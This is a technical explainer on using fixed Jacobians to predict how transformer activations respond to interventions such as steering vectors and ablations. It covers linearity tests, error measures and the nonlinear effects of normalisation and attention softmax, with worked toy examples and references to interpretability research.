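# Predicting Activation Changes in Transformers with Fixed Jacobians

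## Activations, interventions and the Jacobian

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector of often several thousand numbers. Researchers sometimes change one of these vectors partway through the computation to find out what it represents or to alter what the model writes. The change then affects every later layer.

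Running the model again with the change in place shows the actual response. Researchers can estimate the response with less computation by multiplying the change by a Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of a later activation with respect to an earlier one. They compute a fixed Jacobian once and reuse it for changes of other sizes, changes in other directions or different text. Because a transformer is not a linear function, the estimate has some error, and the usefulness of a fixed Jacobian depends on how large that error gets.

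### The residual stream

The standard description of a transformer's interior comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (a vector that the model looks up for that token). A decoder transformer, the type that predicts text one token at a time, then applies a series of blocks. Each block contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that acts on each position separately. Each part reads the current vector, computes an update and adds it to the stream. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

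Writing $h_\ell$ for the residual stream as it enters block $\ell$, the update is

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)), \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell + a_\ell)).$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. In this arrangement, which Llama 3 uses, it acts only on the inputs to attention and the MLP. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this arrangement with two others. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 also normalise the output of each part, so the stream receives $\mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(\cdot)))$. The original 2017 transformer normalised the sum of the stream and each part's output, but modern models have dropped that design, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025). In both current arrangements, only addition changes the stream as it passes from block to block,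 which gives the Jacobian a convenient form.

### Interventions and responses

An intervention deliberately changes an activation $h$ during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), and the later layers then run as usual. Adding a vector $\delta$, called the perturbation, changes $h$ to $h + \delta$. Often $\delta = \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction of interest and the number $\alpha$ is the dose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models, uses this form to insert concepts, and to suppress them with a negative $\alpha$. In other experiments, it removes the component of $h$ along $v$, or swaps two concepts by measuring how much of each concept's direction $h$ contains and exchanging the amounts. These interventions also add a $\delta$ to $h$, but that $\delta$ depends on $h$ itself.

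Measuring the response takes two forward passes over the same tokens, one clean and one with the intervention. Let $f$ stand for everything the network does between the layer of the intervention and the later layer of interest. The response is then the difference

$$f(h + \delta) - f(h).$$

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) treats the effect of random noise in the input embeddings this way. The tokens need to be the same in both runs because, if the model writes its own continuation in each, the two texts can diverge, and the subtraction then mixes the effect of $\delta$ with the effect of reading different words.

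Since the stream is a running sum, the response at the perturbed position is exactly $\delta$ plus the changes in what later blocks add there. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that a vector added early need not have a simple effect later, even though the stream has what Elhage and colleagues call a "deeply linear structure". The stream is linear in the layers' contributions, but adding $v$ changes all the later contributions in nonlinear ways. This argument seems right, and it applies to any prediction of a response from the architecture alone. Predicting the response therefore requires an approximation of how the later contributions change, and the simplest candidate is a derivative.

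### The Jacobian of one block

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the Jacobian is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j},$$

the rate at which the $i$-th number of the later activation changes as the $j$-th number of the earlier one changes and the rest stay put. Column $j$ therefore holds the response, per unit, to a tiny nudge of coordinate $j$. A first-order Taylor expansion turns this into a prediction:

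$$f(h + \delta) \approx f(h) + J\delta.$$

The predicted response is $J\delta$, and the remainder is the measured response minus this prediction. For a smooth $f$, the remainder shrinks with the square of the size of $\delta$, so the prediction is good for small enough perturbations. This follows from Taylor's theorem, which does not give the required size for a given model.

A block computes $h + g(h)$, where $g$ is the total that attention and the MLP add. The derivative of $h$ with respect to itself is the identity matrix $I$, so the Jacobian of the block is

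$$J = I + G, \qquad G = \frac{\partial g}{\partial h}.$$

In the 2017 design, the derivative of the normalisation would multiply this whole expression, leaving no clean identity term. The identity term allows a perturbation to persist from layer to layer, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out. Its share of the Jacobian varies with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ block Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 samples of text. The size of $G$ relative to $J$ fell from 0.963 to 0.518 over the depth of the model, so the early blocks transform a perturbation heavily and the late ones pass much more of it through unchanged. They fed each activation through the block alone, as though the text had a single token, so these figures leave out any effect of attention to other tokens.

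A toy block with two coordinates makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that for $h = (x, y)$ the block adds $g(x, y) = (xy,\; x^2/2)$. At $h = (1, 2)$ it adds $(2, 0.5)$, so the output is $(3, 2.5)$. The Jacobian there is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} y & x \\ x & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the perturbation $\delta = (0.1, 0.2)$ the prediction is $J\delta = (0.5, 0.3)$. Running the block on $(1.1, 2.2)$ gives $(3.52, 2.805)$, so the measured response is $(0.52, 0.305)$ and the remainder is $(0.02, 0.005)$. The prediction is too low by about 4% in the first coordinate and under 2% in the second.

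### Several blocks in a row

To carry a perturbation through more than one block, the chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of the blocks, with the latest on the left:

$$J_{\ell \to L} = J_{L-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1} J_\ell.$$

Each factor is the derivative evaluated at the clean forward pass's activation at that depth. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, writes out the same product for small feedforward networks, evaluating every derivative at values stored from one run.

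Put a second copy of the toy block after the first. The clean activation that reaches it is $(3, 2.5)$, where the Jacobian is

$$J_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 13.5 & 6.5 \\ 10 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The predicted response after both blocks is $(2.65, 1.8)$, against a measured response of about $(2.89, 2.00)$. The shortfall has grown to between 8% and 10%, because the second block starts from a slightly wrong prediction and adds its own error. Using the first block's matrix twice, as if the activation had stayed at $(1, 2)$, would give $(1.8, 0.8)$, which is much worse. The two blocks have identical weights here, so their Jacobians differ only because they are evaluated at different activations. A Jacobian therefore depends on the input as well as the model, and reusing it on other inputs adds another approximation to the Taylor expansion.

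### Source and target positions

So far $h$ has been a single vector, but a text has many tokens, and attention carries a perturbation at one of them to others. It can only carry it forward. A decoder hides later tokens from earlier ones, so a change at the source position $s$ can reach a target position $t$ only if $t$ is the same as $s$ or comes after it. Between any two layers there is one Jacobian for each pair of positions,

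$$J^{(t \leftarrow s)} = \frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,s}},$$

and Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, compute them in this way, with zero whenever the source comes after the target. If one stacks all the pairs into a single large matrix, the zeros fill everything above the diagonal blocks, a shape that *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) derives from the same rule. A text of 100 tokens still leaves 5,050 pairs. At a width of 4,096 they would hold about 85 billion numbers.

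Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, shows what attention contributes to each pair. For one attention head, and without normalisation, the derivative of the output at $t$ with respect to the input at $s$ is

$$[s = t]\, I \;+\; A_{ts} W_O W_V \;+\; \text{(score term)}.$$

The identity term appears only when the source and target are the same position. In the middle term, $A_{ts}$ is the weight with which token $t$ attends to token $s$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from $s$ to $t$. The score term accounts for a less direct effect, the change in attention weights caused by changing the activation at $s$. Because the MLP works on each position separately, it can change a perturbation that has already reached $t$ but cannot move one there from another position.

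A perturbation can take many paths through several blocks. For instance, a perturbation that goes from token 3 to token 5 in two blocks can be at token 3, 4 or 5 after the first block, and the chain rule adds up the matrix products for all three paths. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sum over paths to bound how much a token can influence a prediction.

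When source and target are the same token, the sum has only one term. An effect that moves to a later token cannot return to an earlier one, so the only route from a token to itself stays at that token, and the product of same-position Jacobians is exact for that pair. Other routes contribute only when the target comes later than the source.

### Products without the whole matrix

Researchers rarely need every entry of these matrices. A Jacobian-vector product gives $J\delta$ for one chosen $\delta$. The software carries the activation and the first-order effect of the perturbation through the network together, updating the effect with the derivative of each operation. One such pass covers all target positions. A vector-Jacobian product starts with a direction $u$ in the output, such as the one that raises a particular logit, and runs backwards to give $u^\top J$ at all source positions.

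Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Jacobian Scopes* that computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. On a CPU, their analysis of a French sentence took 153 seconds with the full matrix and 1.4 seconds with a single vector-Jacobian product. The forward pass alone took 0.9 seconds.

Finite differences avoid derivative code altogether. One runs the model with a small step $\varepsilon$ in each direction and computes

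$$J\delta \approx \frac{f(h + \varepsilon\delta) - f(h - \varepsilon\delta)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

If the step is too large, the curvature of $f$ distorts the estimate, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate the difference. With the 16-bit arithmetic that many models use, rounding already becomes a problem at larger steps than it would at higher precision.

### What the map is for

A Jacobian saves computation only when it is reused. For a single perturbation on a single input, a Jacobian-vector product takes at least as much computation as the forward pass that would give the true response. Multiplying by a stored $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix takes about 17 million multiplications, while a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion per token. Comparing thousands of candidate perturbations can therefore save enough computation to make up for building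 the matrix. The Jacobian lens, which decodes activations into vocabulary tokens, goes further by applying one averaged matrix per layer to any text.

Because a Jacobian is a matrix, researchers can also use linear algebra to find which directions most affect the response. Mudarisov and colleagues used Jacobians to separate the directions that affect a model's next-token probabilities from those that barely do. They then perturbed activations by equal lengths along both groups, and at almost every layer the perturbations along the first group changed the output by orders of magnitude more. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied their one-token Jacobians through all 32 blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and found an effective rank of 6.7, so about seven of 4,096 directions accounted for most of the predicted response.

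Finally, a matrix lets us choose an intervention in advance. Given a desired response $r$, we can solve $J\delta = r$ for the smallest suitable $\delta$ instead of trying perturbations one by one. The low effective rank of $J$ makes this difficult. If $J$ shrinks perturbations in some direction a hundredfold, producing a response of length 1 with such a perturbation requires it to have length 100, and the first-order prediction may no longer hold at that size.

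## What a fixed linear map assumes: proportionality and additivity

Some properties of a prediction made with a fixed Jacobian come from matrix multiplication alone. For any number $\alpha$ and any perturbations,

$$J(\alpha\delta) = \alpha J\delta, \qquad J(-\delta) = -J\delta, \qquad J(\delta_1 + \delta_2) = J\delta_1 + J\delta_2.$$

The three equations are proportionality, sign symmetry (proportionality with $\alpha = -1$), and additivity. All three follow from the formula for one coordinate of the prediction, $\sum_j J_{ij}\delta_j$. Multiplying every $\delta_j$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the sum by $\alpha$, and replacing each $\delta_j$ with a sum of two numbers splits the sum into two corresponding sums. Proportionality also means that increasing the dose lengthens the predicted response without changing its direction.

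This derivation uses no facts about the transformer, so a matrix of random numbers would have the same properties. Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha v$ at layer 10, multiplies it by a stored $J$ to predict the change at layer 20, and plots the length of the predicted change against positive doses. The plot is a straight line through the origin, even if $J$ came from an untrained network, so it is not evidence about how the network responds to dose. Chaining several fixed Jacobians doesn't help, since a product of matrices is another matrix. Testing whether the real response is proportional requires a new forward pass at each dose, in which the later layers recompute their outputs.

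A linear map is also additive by definition. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted simple replacements to the MLPs of small language models and measured how far each replacement's output depended on combinations of features. The linear replacement scored 0.000, "purely additive, as it must", while a small two-layer nonlinear network scored about 0.90. The linear replacement would have scored zero for any MLP.

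### Two functions that break the rules

A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. At input 1 its slope is 1, so a fixed Jacobian predicts that doses of −1, −2 and −3 change the output by −1, −2 and −3. The actual changes are all −1, because the output cannot fall below zero. The prediction is exact for every dose of −1 or above, so tests with only positive or small negative doses would not reveal the error.

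The product $xy$ breaks additivity. At $(1, 1)$ both partial derivatives are 1, and raising either input alone by any amount $a$ raises the output by exactly $a$. Additivity would therefore imply that raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2, but it rises by 3, from 1 to 4. Someone who varied only one input at a time would see two perfectly straight lines and still mispredict the effect of changing both.

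The missing 1 is an interaction between the two changes. For a smooth function, one can write it exactly:

$$r(\delta_1 + \delta_2) - r(\delta_1) - r(\delta_2) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2}{\partial s\,\partial t} f(h + s\delta_1 + t\delta_2)\, ds\, dt,$$

where $r(\delta) = f(h+\delta) - f(h)$ is the response. In the example the function along this path is $(1+s)(1+t)$, its mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, and the integral is 1. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses an identity of this form for edits to the weights of two different layers.

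A first-order prediction does even worse for the product at $(0, 0)$. Both derivatives are zero there, and raising either input alone does nothing, but raising both by 1 raises the output by 1. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proves more generally that when two components interact but have no first-order effect, neither gradients nor first-order measurements of one component at a time can identify the interaction. Rescaling the Jacobian cannot fix this, because any multiple of zero is zero.

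A response can also be proportional without being additive. One example is the function that returns the larger of two numbers, starting from $(0, 0)$. Its response to any positive perturbation is proportional to the dose. But raising either number alone by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising both by 1 also raises it by 1, where additivity would require 2.

### Linear and affine predictions

The first-order prediction of a whole later activation, as opposed to a change in it, is

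$$f(h) \approx f(h_0) + J(h - h_0) = Jh + b, \qquad b = f(h_0) - Jh_0.$$

This is an affine map, a linear map plus a constant. Dropping $b$ leaves the linear map $Jh$, whose output can be very different. For the toy block of the previous section at $h = (1, 2)$, $Jh$ is $(5, 3)$ and the true output is $(3, 2.5)$, so $b$ must be $(-2, -0.5)$. Doubling $h$ doubles $Jh$ but not $Jh + b$. However, subtracting a clean prediction from a perturbed one cancels the constant, so both versions predict the same response, $J\delta$.

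If a differentiable function satisfies $f(ch) = c f(h)$ for all positive $c$, then its Jacobian $J$ at $h$ satisfies $Jh = f(h)$, which follows from differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$. A ReLU unit has this property. At input 1, $Jh$ reproduces its output exactly, but the same $J$ predicts that adding −3 to the input will change the output by −3, when the actual change is −1. So a matrix that reconstructs an activation may still fail to predict the effects of interventions. Transformers lack this property, and *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the ordinary Jacobian at an input does not exactly reconstruct the output there.

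In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) used the affine form to predict how a model completes facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They averaged $J$ and $b$ over eight examples of a relation and applied the result to new subjects. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested affine maps on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The full map for capitals named 12 capitals correctly, and its constant alone named none. Combining the constant for capitals with the subject-dependent matrix term for largest cities also gave 12 correct capitals. These results suggest that the constant specifies which relation to complete, while the matrix term identifies the country.

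The constant matters less for other relations. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) finds that the averaged Jacobian alone does nearly as well as the affine map on morphology (different forms of a word). The Jacobian lens also omits the constant.

An affine map can come from a least-squares fit instead of a derivative. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the tangent at one activation with the affine map that has the smallest mean squared error over a distribution of activations. For a ReLU unit whose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line is $x/2 + 1/4$. At an input of 0.8, the tangent has slope 1 and predicts the effect of a small perturbation exactly, while the fitted line predicts half the true response. The fitted line is more accurate on average across inputs, but no slope removes all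 the error, because the function bends at zero.

### Proportional in dose, different across inputs

A dose curve can be straight on one text even if the matrix that fits it fails on another. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of a network that is exactly linear in every context. A perturbation along one direction, $e_1$, always produces the same response, while one along another direction, $e_2$, produces a response of constant size that is positive in half the contexts and negative in the other half.

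Every dose sweep in this network gives a straight line, and each context's own Jacobian predicts the responses in that context exactly. But these Jacobians average to zero along $e_2$, so the averaged Jacobian predicts no response to a perturbation in that direction, even though every context responds to it. A fixed Jacobian can also fail when the Jacobian is the same on every text. If a ReLU unit had input 1 on every text, its response would still level off once a negative dose pushed the input below zero. Testing a fixed Jacobian therefore requires varying both the text and the dose.

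### Direction, size and ranking

A fixed Jacobian can predict the direction of a response correctly but get its size wrong. Hernandez and colleagues expected this because layer normalisation discards the overall scale of a vector. Their averaged Jacobians underestimated how much the output changed, so they multiplied the matrix by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1 to compensate. Their main measure, faithfulness, is the share of cases in which the affine map and the full model give the same top token. Because this measure depends only on which token ranks first, a map can score well even if it gets the size of the response quite wrong.

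A prediction with the right direction but the wrong size can put the wrong token first. Suppose two tokens have clean logits of 5 and 3, and the Jacobian predicts changes of 0 and 3, which would put the second token ahead by 6 to 5. If the real changes are 0 and 1.5, the predicted direction is right but the predicted size is twice the real one, and the first token stays ahead by 5 to 4.5. Whether an error in size alters the ranking depends on how close the clean logits were.

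Erramilli found an error that was mostly in the size of the predicted effects. In a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, a gradient-based map explained 94% of the variance in the responses to new combinations of interventions at a scale of 5, and 82% at a scale of 8. The real effects had started to saturate, so the map overpredicted them. Multiplying the whole map by a single fitted number raised the explained variance at a scale of 8 to 96%. This correction is simple, but needing a different multiplier at a different scale means that the responses are not proportional to the interventions.

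### Normalisation after the matrix

The Jacobian lens does not report $Jh$ directly. Its token probabilities are

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(Jh)),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Normalisation gives the same result for $z$ and $cz$ whenever $c$ is positive, apart from a tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. Doubling $h$ doubles $Jh$ and leaves every token probability where it was. Rohweder and colleagues could drop $\beta$ from their own version of the lens for this reason. In the affine map $\beta$ had mattered, because it scaled the matrix term against a constant that stayed the same.

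Unlike rescaling the whole activation, adding a perturbation can change the direction of $Jh$, but the scores still need not change linearly with the dose. Suppose $Jh = (1, 0)$, $Jv = (0, 1)$, and the normalisation divides a vector by its length. At dose $\alpha$, the second coordinate becomes $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, which is 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95 for doses of 1, 2 and 3. The normalisation causes this flattening, since $J$ is fixed and the calculation doesn't run the later layers. Someone who computes lens scores this way could easily mistake the flattening for saturation inside the network, just as they could mistake the straight line in $Jh$ for evidence that the network is linear.

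### Tests that could refute linearity

The most direct test is a dose sweep: run the model at several values of $\alpha$ and compare each measured response with a straight line. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, define the error for a single output number as

$$\eta_{\mathrm{nl}}(\alpha) = \frac{|r(\alpha) - \alpha\, r'(0)|}{|\alpha\, r'(0)|}.$$

They perturbed layer 7 of a GPT-2-style model on a list of countries and capitals ending in "The capital of Spain is", and measured the logit of "Madrid" minus that of "London". They estimated the slope $r'(0)$ from the measured responses to small doses, and the error of the fitted line stayed mostly below 0.20 over the range they plotted. Because the slope came from measured responses, this sweep tests whether the network is locally linear but doesn't test any particular Jacobian. To test a given $J$, one would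 replace the fitted line with the prediction from $J$.

How the error changes with dose helps to locate its cause. The remainder shrinks with the square of a small perturbation, a point that *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) applies to steering. Halving a small dose should therefore roughly halve the relative error if the slope is correct and nonzero. If the relative error instead levels off at a nonzero value as the dose shrinks, the slope is wrong, perhaps because $J$ came from a different text. If the relative error rises again at very small doses, the likely cause is rounding.

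Doses should be measured in a unit that reflects the scale of the activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports that two activations from ordinary text are about 82 units apart on average in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, so a dose of 1 is tiny there. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) expresses doses as multiples of the average length of the vectors it perturbs, which makes them comparable between layers. A sweep should also extend to the dose the researcher plans to use. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a study of recurrent world models, is careful to present its Jacobian relation as local and makes no claim about its accuracy at the size of the study's actual interventions.

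The sign-reversal test needs only two perturbed runs. If the response is linear, $r(\delta) + r(-\delta)$ is zero. Quadratic terms have the same sign in both runs, so they add instead of cancelling. The ReLU unit at input 1 fails the test, with responses of 3 and −1 to doses of 3 and −3. A function that levels off equally on both sides, such as tanh at zero, passes at every dose, so sign reversal cannot replace a sweep over dose sizes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) combines the two by testing 46 single-layer Jacobians at doses from −0.5 to 0.5 times an existing vector. The error was around 5% for doses between −0.1 and 0.1.

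A test of additivity compares three perturbed runs, one with $\delta_1$, one with $\delta_2$ and one with both. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez divide the difference between the joint response and the sum of the separate responses by the combined size of the separate responses. This error, too, mostly stayed below 0.20. Two perpendicular perturbations of length 1 have a sum of length $\sqrt{2}$, so some of the error can come from the joint perturbation being larger rather than from an interaction between the two.

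Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested mixtures of directions without assuming proportionality. They moved an activation in one direction, in another, and in mixtures of the two, running a new forward pass each time, and measured how far it had to move before the response crossed a threshold. Under a fixed Jacobian, the squared length of the response is $\delta^\top J^\top J \delta$, so the perturbations that just reach the threshold form an ellipse. They fitted a curve whose exponent $p$ is 2 for an ellipse, and found a $p$ of about 2.3 for directions that represent concepts such as gender and about 2 for random directions. A value above 2 means that an even mixture has to move further to reach the threshold than it would if the curve were an ellipse.

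The fit assumes an ellipse whose axes line up with the two directions, so a fixed Jacobian could also push $p$ above 2 if the two separate responses partly cancelled each other. Reversing one of the directions would test for this, because the cancellation would become reinforcement. Values near 2 do not establish proportionality, because the fit allows any steadily increasing relationship between dose and response.

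Interactions matter in some settings and not in others. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) changed pairs of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B on a translation task and found that the best strength differed between the two neurons in a pair. Changing some single neurons with large predicted gains lowered the score of the correct word. For refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B, however, Erramilli found that a calibrated map with no interaction terms explained 98% of the variance on new interventions, and adding pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement.

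### Baselines

Comparing a chosen direction with random ones shows how much of a result is specific to that direction. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, which steers a model towards a target word, random directions also crossed the success threshold on the easiest images. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions drawn uniformly at random changed GPT-2's output less than directions obtained by subtracting one random vector from another, where the vectors had the same covariance as real activations. Comparing a concept direction only with uniformly drawn ones therefore overstates how much of its effect is specific to it. A test of $J$ would ideally measure its error on both kinds of random direction.

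The other useful baseline predicts that the response equals the perturbation $\delta$, which is the same as setting $J = I$. The residual connection makes this baseline strong, particularly over a few late blocks that pass much of a perturbation through unchanged. A Jacobian that predicts no better than this baseline has captured nothing useful about what the intervening blocks do.

### Measuring the error

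Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of two vectors, so multiplying a prediction by a hundred does not change it. For the ReLU unit at a dose of −3, the predicted change of −3 and the real change of −1 have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. In the toy block, the perturbation $(1, 2)$ has a predicted response of $(5, 3)$ and a measured response of $(7, 3.5)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.997, but the remainder is 26% as long as the measured response. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) bases its linearity score on cosine similarity alone, so a high score there does not show that the output has the right size.

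Relative error, the length of the remainder divided by the length of the measured response, covers both direction and size:

$$E = \frac{\|f(h+\delta) - f(h) - J\delta\|}{\|f(h+\delta) - f(h)\|}.$$

Some researchers divide the error by the predicted change instead of the measured change, which can give a very different percentage. For the ReLU unit at −3, the error is 200% of the measured change and 67% of the predicted change.

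In every version, the denominator must be a change, not a whole activation. With the smaller perturbation $(0.1, 0.2)$ from the previous section, the toy block's output changes from $(3, 2.5)$ to $(3.52, 2.805)$. Here is how three predictions of that change compare.

| Prediction | Predicted response | Error relative to the change | Error relative to the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | $(0, 0)$ | 100% | 13% |
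| Copy the perturbation | $(0.1, 0.2)$ | 72% | 10% |
| Jacobian | $(0.5, 0.3)$ | 3.4% | 0.5% |

Predicting no change scores fairly well in the last column, and the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed outputs is above 0.999. A transformer's residual stream carries most of the old activation forward, so almost any prediction of the whole vector scores well.

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the next layer's and got linearity scores of about 0.99. The scores fell significantly when they subtracted the earlier activation and fitted only what each block added. Whipp left out the residual stream from the start and found that the best affine map explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance in an MLP's output, depending on which of GPT-2's twelve MLPs was fitted. Both results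 come from fits across many inputs, not from interventions, but the residual stream inflates both kinds of score in the same way.

Very small changes are hard to measure. When the response is near zero, dividing by it gives a very large relative error even if the remainder is negligible. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports the median relative error because a single block that adds almost nothing to the stream can dominate the maximum. Rounding errors also made its check fail spuriously at low numerical precision. They can distort measured responses in the same way, so measurements at small doses need 32-bit arithmetic and should include the absolute error alongside the relative one.

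## Where a transformer's response departs from a straight line

Much of a transformer is linear. When the input changes, adding an update to the residual stream and multiplying a vector by a weight matrix both give a proportional change in output, however large the input change is, so a Jacobian represents them exactly. The errors come from three nonlinear components: normalisation, which divides a vector by its own length; attention, which multiplies activations together and applies a softmax; and the MLP, whose units switch on and off. These components depart from linearity in different ways, so a fixed Jacobian can predict too much change in one place and too little in another.

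### Normalisation

Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its root mean square. Apart from constant factors, this is $h/\lVert h\rVert$, whose derivative is

$$\frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(I - \frac{hh^\top}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\right).$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of a perturbation that lies along $h$, and the factor in front divides the rest by the length of $h$. LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so its derivative removes any perturbation that adds the same number to every coordinate.

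Suppose $h$ has length 5 and we add a perpendicular perturbation of length $s$. The Jacobian predicts that the normalised output moves by $s/5$ in the direction of the perturbation. But the new activation has length $\sqrt{25+s^2}$, so the output actually moves by $s/\sqrt{25+s^2}$ in that direction.

| Size of perturbation $s$ | Predicted movement | Actual movement | What remains along the original direction |
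|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.894 | 0.447 |

The prediction of 2 is impossible because the normalised vector has length 1. The relative error depends only on the ratio of $s$ to the length of $h$, which is another reason to measure doses against the scale of the activations. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer, and *Angular Steering* (2025) gives this as a reason why steering by addition needs a carefully tuned dose. After normalisation, adding a vector rotates the activation. In the example, the angle of rotation is 11° at $s = 1$ and 63° at $s = 10$, and it cannot reach 90°.

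The last column shows that a large perturbation also shrinks the rest of the layer's input, because normalisation divides the whole vector by one number and the perturbation increases that number. If $h$ has a component of 2 along some unrelated direction, the layer's input along that direction falls from 0.4 to 0.18 after a perturbation with $s = 10$. The Jacobian predicts no change, since a small perpendicular perturbation lengthens $h$ only in proportion to $s^2$.

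Normalisation cancels any positive rescaling of $h$, so a perturbation along $h$ changes the output only if it points opposite to $h$ and is longer than $h$. The Jacobian predicts no change even in that case. For example, adding −6 along the direction of an activation of length 5 leaves −1, so the normalised output along that direction changes from 1 to −1.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that if one adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at every position, then as $\alpha$ grows the logits approach those obtained by normalising and unembedding $v$ alone, whatever the prompt. Later blocks read normalised inputs, so their updates stay bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. A fixed Jacobian instead predicts logits that grow without limit. When Taimeskhanov et al. steered with a vector for joy at a dose of 200, the most likely next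 tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic".

Removing something from the stream has the opposite effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied why deleting an attention head often lowers the correct token's logit by less than the head had contributed. If $S$ and $S'$ are the final normalisation scales before and after the deletion, and no later attention or MLP responds, the change is exactly

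$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct},$$

where $\Delta\text{direct}$ is the change in the head's own contribution. Say the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the deletion shrinks the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because normalisation has amplified everything that remained. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of tokens when they substituted the head's output from unrelated text, and on all of them when they set its output to zero. They estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the compensation. A linear map that holds the scale fixed misses this effect entirely, while a true derivative includes the first-order change in the scale.

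Compensation by later layers can also be linear. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signed strength, or dose, of a contrast on a factual task in models from four families. In 68 of 81 downstream directions, the response followed a constant plus a slope times the dose. They argue that the apparent repair is a counterweight that was already operating before the intervention. A Jacobian can capture such a counterweight as a negative slope.

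### Attention

A softmax turns attention scores $z$ into positive weights $p$ that add up to 1. Its Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top.$$

With two tokens and equal scores, both attention weights are 0.5, and the slope of each weight with respect to its own score is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If one score rises by 1, a straight line with this slope gives a weight of 0.75, and the actual weight is 0.731. If the score rises by 4, the line gives 1.5, which is impossible because a weight cannot exceed 1, and the actual weight is 0.982.

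Softmax is most sensitive to changes in score when two tokens split the weight equally. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) shows that the spectral norm of the softmax Jacobian (the most it can stretch any vector) reaches its maximum of 1/2 there. A Jacobian computed at this point therefore overestimates the effect of a large change in score. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends the limit of 1/2 to other measures of length.

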